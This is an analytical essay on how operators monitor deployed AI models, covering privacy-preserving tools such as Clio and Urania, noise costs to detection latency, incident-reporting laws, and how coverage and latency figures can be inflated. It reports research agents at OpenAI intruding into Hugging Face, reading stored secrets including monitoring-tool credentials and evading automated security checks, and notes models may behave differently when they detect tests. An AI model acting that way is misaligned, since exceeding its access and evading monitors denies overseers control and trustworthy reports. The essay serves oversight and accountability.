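Classifiers look for predefined kinds of misuse. An operator can find out what else people do with a model by grouping conversations and reading only descriptions of the groups. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described such a system in *Clio* in December 2024. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups summaries whose numbers are close together. A model then writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a final automatic check looks for any remaining private information.

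On nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. It has also found misuse that is hard to see in a single conversation, such as a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines.

Clio's minimum group size limits how soon it can reveal something new. Suppose a group must contain at least 100 users, and a new harmful behaviour affects ten more users each day. The group can't appear for ten days even if Clio processes every conversation, and it may never appear if the cases are different enough to be split across several groups. Topic summaries mostly track P(x), the mix of questions. If a model starts flattering people who ask about careers, the career group stays the same size. To detect the change, the operator would have to ask for summaries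 of how the assistant behaved.

Clio relies on a model to leave out private details, with no mathematical guarantee that it will. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) provides such a guarantee through differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can change the published result. The system adds noise when it groups the conversations. It then counts keywords within each group, adds noise to those counts and drops keywords that few conversations share. A language model writes each group's description from the remaining keywords, without seeing any conversation.

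Language-model judges preferred Urania's summaries to those of a Clio-like system without formal privacy in up to 70% of comparisons. The judges compared how the summaries read, so their preference doesn't show that Urania finds as many topics, and stronger privacy settings produced fewer topics. In a test of whether an attacker could tell that a given conversation was in the data, the attack reached an AUC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the other system, where 0.5 is chance. The measured privacy gain is small because the attack barely beat chance against either system. Urania's formal guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, but the noise that provides it hides rare behaviour, which is often what safety monitoring is meant to find.

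### Processing inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can hide text from the people who run the computer that processes it. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave. Before any text arrives, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program running there, which is called remote attestation. The customer's software releases the decryption key only if the statement matches an approved version. The monitor then reads the text inside the enclave, and only the permitted result, such as an alert category or a count, leaves it.

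The hardware doesn't change the judge's recall or false-positive rate, so a monitor that misses 40% of cases outside an enclave will miss 40% inside one. But it makes mistakes harder to investigate. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates directly affect latency. After a new kind of attack, the operator wants to change the monitor within hours, but a changed program no longer matches the approved version, so someone has to check and approve it again.

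An enclave also doesn't limit what its results reveal. If a small law firm is the only customer in a slice, a daily count of flagged conversations for that slice reveals information about the firm. An operator can address this by adding differential privacy to the results. Google's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) describes a system that combines the two. A language model inside secure hardware sorts transcripts from a phone's recording app into categories, and only noisy totals come out.

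### How much latency formal privacy costs

Differential privacy has an exact definition, so its effect on latency can be calculated. A procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of results S,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

At ε = 1, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 2.72. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

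Consider again a rise in bad outputs from 1% to 2%, with one false alarm per million reports. Suppose a program on each user's device judges the output and sends a yes/no report. To protect the user even from the operator, the device randomises the report. At ε = 1 it sends the true answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise. If a share *p* of outputs are bad, the share of "bad" reports is

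$$q = 0.269 + 0.462\,p$$

The fault therefore raises the reported rate only from 27.36% to 27.82%. The evidence per report falls from 0.00391 to 0.0000535, so the first-order latency grows from about 3,530 reports to about 258,000, or 73 times as many.

Suppose instead that the operator sees the true answers for 1,000 judged outputs a day, counts the bad ones and adds noise once, before anyone else sees the count. One output can change the count by at most 1, so Laplace noise with a variance of 2 is enough at ε = 1. Chance variation already gives the count a variance of 9.9 before the fault and 19.6 after it. The noise increases that variance by 20% and 10% respectively, and latency grows by about the same amount.

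| Who adds the noise | First-order formula | Diffusion approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3,530 | 1,800 |
| The operator, once a day, ε = 1 | 3,900 to 4,200 | 2,000 to 2,200 |
| Each device, ε = 4 | 8,800 | 4,000 |
| Each device, ε = 2 | 54,000 | 18,000 |
| Each device, ε = 1 | 258,000 | 58,000 |

The gap arises because the operator adds noise once per thousand outputs, while the devices add it to every report. With randomised reports, the fault raises the daily number of "bad" reports by only 4.6, from 273.6 to 278.2, and the number varies by about 14 from day to day. With noise on the total, the fault raises the count by 10, and the count varies by about 3.4 before the fault. Unlike randomised reports, noise on the total protects users only from people who see the published count, not from the operator, who has still read every judged output. Running the count inside an enclave could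 give most of the protection of randomised reports with less noise.

A large service can offset much of the noise by collecting more reports. If devices send randomised reports at ε = 1 for all 100,000 daily interactions, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days, detection takes about 3.4 days by the first-order formula. A 1% sample without noise takes about as long, at 3.5 days. In this example, privacy requires a hundred times as many reports for roughly the same detection time, and every device must be able to run a judge.

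Even with a trusted operator, noise increases detection latency more in small slices. When the daily sample of 1,000 is spread over 125 slices, each slice has eight judged outputs a day. Their count has a variance of about 0.08, far less than the variance of 2 that the noise adds, and by a rough calculation the noise makes latency in a slice more than ten times as long. Adding the noise to monthly totals instead would less than double latency. A monthly count loses little, since a fault in one slice takes months to detect at this coverage anyway.

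These figures are for noise that hides a single output rather than all of one person's outputs. If somebody can contribute up to 20 judged outputs a day, hiding that person's whole day requires noise with a standard deviation of about 28, nearly three times the rise of 10 that the operator wants to detect. Detection then takes roughly forty times as long as without noise. Protection also weakens as the same person appears in more counts. Someone who appears in 30 daily counts at ε = 1 has a combined guarantee of only ε = 30, which allows a probability ratio of about ten trillion.

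*Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2018) adds the noise within the detection procedure. Its online method computes a likelihood statistic, similar to a CUSUM total, over a window of recent data, and adds noise to the statistic and the alarm threshold. After an alarm, a second private step estimates when the change began. The amount of noise depends on how far one record can move the statistic. In the 1%-to-2% example, turning a good output into a bad one moves the sum by 0.703, whatever the size of the service. The method assumes that the operator knows the distributions before and after the change. *Privately Detecting Changes in Unknown Distributions* (Cummings and colleagues, 2020) removes that assumption by comparing the ranks of observations, which suits an operator that can't predict the next fault.

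### The case for monitoring less

Monitoring can change what people are willing to ask. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, though reading them was legal. A chatbot user may be similarly reluctant to describe an addiction or a legal problem if someone might read it. OpenAI argues that conversations with AI deserve strong protection, with automated monitoring for serious misuse and human review only for the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life. Limiting human review may reassure some users, but views of the Wikipedia articles fell even though readers had no reason to think a person was looking at their particular page views. If worried users move to models on their own machines, the provider also loses coverage of their conversations.

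Stored conversations can leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million log entries, including chat histories. Providers may also be unable to delete conversations. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. Encryption and short retention periods reduce these risks, and so does storing fewer conversations. At 100,000 sessions a day, keeping every session for 30 days puts three million at risk at any time, compared with 30,000 if the provider keeps a random 1% sample.

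Staff might also misuse logs, or a company might later use them for another purpose. Anthropic addresses these risks with its access log and a promise not to train on business data without permission. Customers who store the text themselves depend less on such promises.

European data-protection law requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Many businesses have further duties. For instance, Anthropic's customers told the company that rules on privileged legal material and drug-safety reports restrict who may see a conversation.

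Whether an operator needs to keep users' conversations depends on what it wants to detect. Some ways of noticing and investigating a decline in a model's quality don't require keeping everyone's conversations for a month. The operator can ask the system fixed questions, which uses no user data, and score a small sample of traffic without keeping the text. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic also planned tools for debugging user feedback while preserving privacy.

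The argument for retention is stronger for deliberate misuse that an attacker spreads over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempts to misuse AI models, and that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. But its announcement doesn't include the number of misuse cases that live scoring missed and Anthropic caught only because it had kept the text. That number would help customers judge whether the retention rule is worth the loss of privacy. Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention until the new safeguards are ready. It may consider those customers less risky, or it may have given way to their objections.

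## Do any rules require these figures, and can outsiders check them?

No law requires Anthropic to publish that number. The European Union, California and New York have rules about serious AI incidents, but none requires an operator to state its detection latency or coverage.

### The duty to monitor

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring these figures. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The monitoring has to be "proportionate" to the technology and its risks, but the article sets no minimum share of decisions to review, so a provider could call its monitoring proportionate whether it read every decision or 1% of them.

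The Act also requires a written monitoring plan. The 2026 amendments give the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for these plans (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The template could include a field for a coverage figure and define the total used to calculate it.

The law can also reduce the total used to calculate coverage. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, an explanatory note to the Act, monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data of police and other law-enforcement users. Suppose a provider sells an image-search tool to shops and police forces, and 3,000 of its 10,000 daily searches contain such data. If the provider monitors the other 7,000, it covers 70% of all use but 100% of the use it may examine.

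Sources disagree about when these duties begin. The amendments postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list of postponed rules doesn't include the articles on monitoring and incident reporting, which are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore lists both articles as applicable to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reporting. The later dates seem more workable, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed.

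Most systems already on the market by those dates will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A serving fault or a shift in users' questions can change a system's behaviour without changing its design, so an older system could drift for years while its provider has no duty to monitor it.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill prescribes no particular standards for the frameworks and reports, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer could write that it monitors its internal agents and leave out what share of their sessions it reads.

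### When the reporting clocks start

The rules on reporting incidents do contain numbers. The table includes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and New York's RAISE Act. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Incident | Latest time for the first report | Event that starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
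| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days | The provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A person's death | 10 days | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The same |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
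| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers it |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns of it |

All of these deadlines start when somebody at the company, or a customer using the system, knows about the incident, so they limit the time to disclosure but not detection latency. The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires a report immediately once the provider has established that its system probably caused the incident, but that too depends on what the provider knows.

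Suppose one operator detects a harmful fault within an hour and reports it on day 15. Another has no monitor, learns of a similar fault from a newspaper after 300 days and reports it the next day. Counted from when each operator learned of its fault, the first took about fifteen days to report and the second took one, although the second fault went unreported for 286 days longer. An operator that never notices a fault has no deadline. In the EU, the duty to monitor actively should discourage operators from staying unaware of faults, but a regulator would have to show that the monitoring was disproportionately weak.

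OpenAI's access to the Australian Medicare portal shows how much a reporting deadline can shift depending on whether it runs from the incident or from its discovery. The access took place on 18 June, and OpenAI found it in mid-August, although it may not have met any law's definition of a reportable incident. A 15-day deadline running from discovery would have fallen at the end of August, more than ten weeks after the access. If the 15 days had run from the access, the report would have been due on 3 July, about six weeks before OpenAI discovered it.

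The California State Assembly's analysis gives SB 53's reporting deadline as 15 days "of the incident", but the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets it at 15 days "of discovering" the incident. Under the Assembly's wording, any developer with a detection latency above 15 days would automatically break the law. This would strongly encourage good monitoring, but it would also punish developers for missing faults that no available monitor could have caught.

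SB 53 doesn't limit detection latency, but the incident reports it requires can be used to estimate that latency. The state's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident. Suppose a developer gives 1 March as that date and files on 20 June. If it met the deadline of 15 days after discovery, its latency was between 96 and 111 days. If the form also asked for the date of discovery, the latency could be calculated exactly.

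The public can't do this calculation, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may share them with the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) reports that even those copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The state's emergency office must also produce an anonymized summary of the incidents every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The summary could include the typical time between incident and report without naming any company, but the statute doesn't require that.

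There may be few reports to summarize because SB 53 targets catastrophic risks, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as harms involving more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An update that makes a model flatter users, or a fault that makes its answers worse, would be unlikely to qualify, even if it went unnoticed for a year.

The EU rules also have a gap around activity inside a company. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins when a developer places the model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. California, by contrast, requires its reporting form to cover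 whether an incident involved internal use.

### What the companies have promised

The closest thing to a minimum for coverage is a rule OpenAI set for itself. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, which are more capable than Sol, the rule also covers all other tool use.

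That is 100% of a stated total, which is more than any of the laws require. The total still depends on a judgement about capability. A model becomes more capable during training, so OpenAI has to test it often enough to notice when it reaches the capability threshold. Anything the model does before that test may go unmonitored.

OpenAI's main commitments on speed are two 30-minute targets, one for alerting staff and one for pausing activity after a severe alert. Both periods start only after a monitor has found something. In the earlier example of an agent that does harm ten minutes into a six-hour session, 6 hours and 20 minutes pass before the review. The two targets allow up to another hour, so 7 hours and 20 minutes could pass before the pause even if every target is met. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond, which would limit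 response time at night and on weekends.

Hugging Face likewise counts from the signal in its promise to page a responder within minutes. Neither company has set a target for the time between onset and alarm. That is harder to promise, because a company can control how fast its software sends a message but not how visible the next fault will be. It could still promise, for example, that its monitors will find 80% of planted faults within a day.

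Some claims about coverage have become less exact. In March OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In its August account, it said its monitoring before the incident covered "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. Both can be true, but a reader can't tell whether the coverage, the total it was measured against or only the wording changed. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* quotes the company as saying it "expanded the coverage of our monitoring systems", but the quote doesn't state the coverage before or after the expansion.

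In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could check most of what a published figure leaves out, such as which workloads the logs omit or how many alarms staff dismissed. The arrangement's value depends on whether evaluators can choose what to examine and publish their findings without the company's approval. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chose the period they could study.

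### How a figure can improve while the monitoring stays the same

Suppose ten changes affect a service in one year. Its monitors catch eight, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 40 days, and never catch the other two. The median latency over all ten is seven days.

If the operator leaves out the two changes its monitors missed, the median falls to five and a half days. The operator could also measure latency from the first user complaint instead of from the onset. If a complaint came two days before each alarm, all eight latencies would become two days, and the operator could truthfully report that it confirms problems within two days of the first sign.

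The operator can shorten the latency further by lowering the alarm threshold before a test. In the earlier example of a rise in bad outputs from 1% to 2%, a CUSUM set to give one false alarm per million judged outputs takes about 1,800 judged outputs to detect the change. With one false alarm per 10,000, it takes about 670. An operator that changes the setting for the week of the test will report a latency 63% shorter, and can then change it back so that its staff handle the extra false alarms only for that week. Lowering the threshold also raises recall, because a monitor that flags more sessions catches more of the real cases.

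An operator can make its coverage look better by leaving traffic out of the total, just as it can make its latency look better by starting the clock late. For example, an operator with 400,000 daily conversations in its own app and 600,000 through its API could monitor only the app and accurately report 100% coverage of "consumer conversations", even though 60% of its conversations are unmonitored.

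A monitor gets its most flattering results when it is tested on faults that are already known, as with OpenAI's claim that its revised monitor would have caught the Hugging Face intrusion. In the extreme case, an operator could write one rule for each of its last ten incidents, detect all ten in a replay, and still miss the next incident.

A capable model may also behave differently when it detects a test or a monitor, a concern Rao and colleagues raise about evaluations in general. The cases an operator can use to estimate recall may therefore be easier to catch than the rest, which would make the estimate too high.

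### What an outsider could test

Before OpenAI published its technical account of the Hugging Face incident, outsiders could do little except ask questions. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes a 13-point list from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, and a table from the security company Penligent. The table lists eight details OpenAI had not disclosed, including how the model got out and what it accessed. OpenAI published its account about a month later. Much of it came from internal logs, which outsiders could not have examined without the company's permission.

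An outsider can test latency and recall together by planting faults unannounced. The outsider chooses each fault's type, size and start time, and so knows exactly when it began. One or two senior people at the company approve the test without telling the monitoring team, so the team can't loosen a threshold in time. OpenAI already plans tripwires and automated probes that regularly test its controls, and an outside evaluator could choose some of those probes.

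Such a test needs many planted faults. If monitors find 14 of 20 within a day, the observed success rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Narrowing that range to ten points either way takes about 80 faults. The outsider should also count the alarms in ordinary weeks. If a monitor normally gives one false alarm every two months but gives five during the test, it was probably running with a different threshold.

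**Sampling the unmonitored part** tests the coverage figure. An outsider first checks the total number of sessions against a record that the monitoring team doesn't keep. For example, if billing and computing records show 1.2 million sessions and the monitoring system counts 1 million, at least a sixth of all sessions are missing from the monitoring system's total. The outsider then reads a random sample of the sessions that the monitor skipped. If it skipped 20,000 sessions and a random 300 of them contain no misconduct, probably fewer than 1% of the skipped sessions, or 200, contain any. Traffic under zero data retention leaves no text to read, so an outsider can check only its volume.

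**An independent second monitor** makes it possible to estimate recall on real traffic from how many cases both monitors find. It should work differently from the first and be out of reach of the agents it watches. The Next Web reports that during the Hugging Face incident, agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid humans. A second monitor that includes human readers might therefore catch cases that two automated monitors both miss.

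Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and make companies publish agent traces showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Anyone could then run a second monitor on them. But traces can contain passwords, personal data and working attack methods, so for most systems, supervised access for a few evaluators seems more realistic than publication.

**Probing through the API** doesn't require the provider's cooperation. A customer who sends the same questions every week can date a change to within seven days and compare that date with the provider's account. Suppose the answers change between 3 and 10 May, and the provider later announces that a fault began on 15 June and that it caught the fault in a day. Either the provider has the wrong start date or there were two changes. The customer can't tell from these probes when the provider's own alarm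 went off, and can't use them to test the provider's internal systems.

Outsiders can also test how well a provider monitors misuse, but they need the provider's permission because the test breaks the terms of use. A researcher could open 50 accounts, send forbidden requests from each, and record which accounts the provider warns or suspends and when it does so. If the provider acts on 20 accounts, it flagged at least 40% of the 50, since it may have flagged others without acting on them.

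Among the bodies mentioned here, the EU's AI Office has the broadest legal powers to demand this kind of access. The 2026 amendments put it in charge of supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, it may inspect offices in the EU, copy records, question staff, order access to the system and appoint independent auditors. It can fine a company for supplying incorrect information, which could include a false coverage figure, but the company has no duty to calculate that figure unless somebody asks for it.

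### What a credible report contains

A reader can judge a monitoring claim from five facts. The table lists each one with invented figures for one month of an agent service.

| Fact | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 million sessions, including tests and contractors' work; the monitor read 2.4 million | The operator can leave out whatever it doesn't monitor |
| Recall by behaviour | Data theft: 140 of 200 unannounced planted cases. Sabotage: 90 of 200. Flattery: no monitor | High coverage can hide a monitor that recognizes little |
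| False-alarm interval | 60 days on average, at the thresholds used in the tests | The operator can buy speed with alarms that nobody will read |
| Clock start | Median latency of nine days, from the start of each planted change to the first correct alarm | The operator can start counting when it notices the problem |
| Missed cases | 9 of 30 planted changes not found within 30 days; users first reported 3 of 11 real ones | The average includes only successes |

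A reader can calculate from the first two rows that traffic coverage is 80%. The same rows give an effective coverage of 56% for data theft, 36% for sabotage and zero for flattery, if misconduct is as common in the unread sessions as in the rest.

An operator may object that publishing recall for each behaviour would show attackers where the monitor is weakest. Anthropic omits the details of how to disable its monitoring from the public version of its risk report, presumably for that reason. An operator could publish the other four facts and give the recall figures to an outside evaluator, who would publicly confirm that recall exceeds a stated level. The evaluator would need to choose the planted cases, because an operator that picks its own can reach almost any level.
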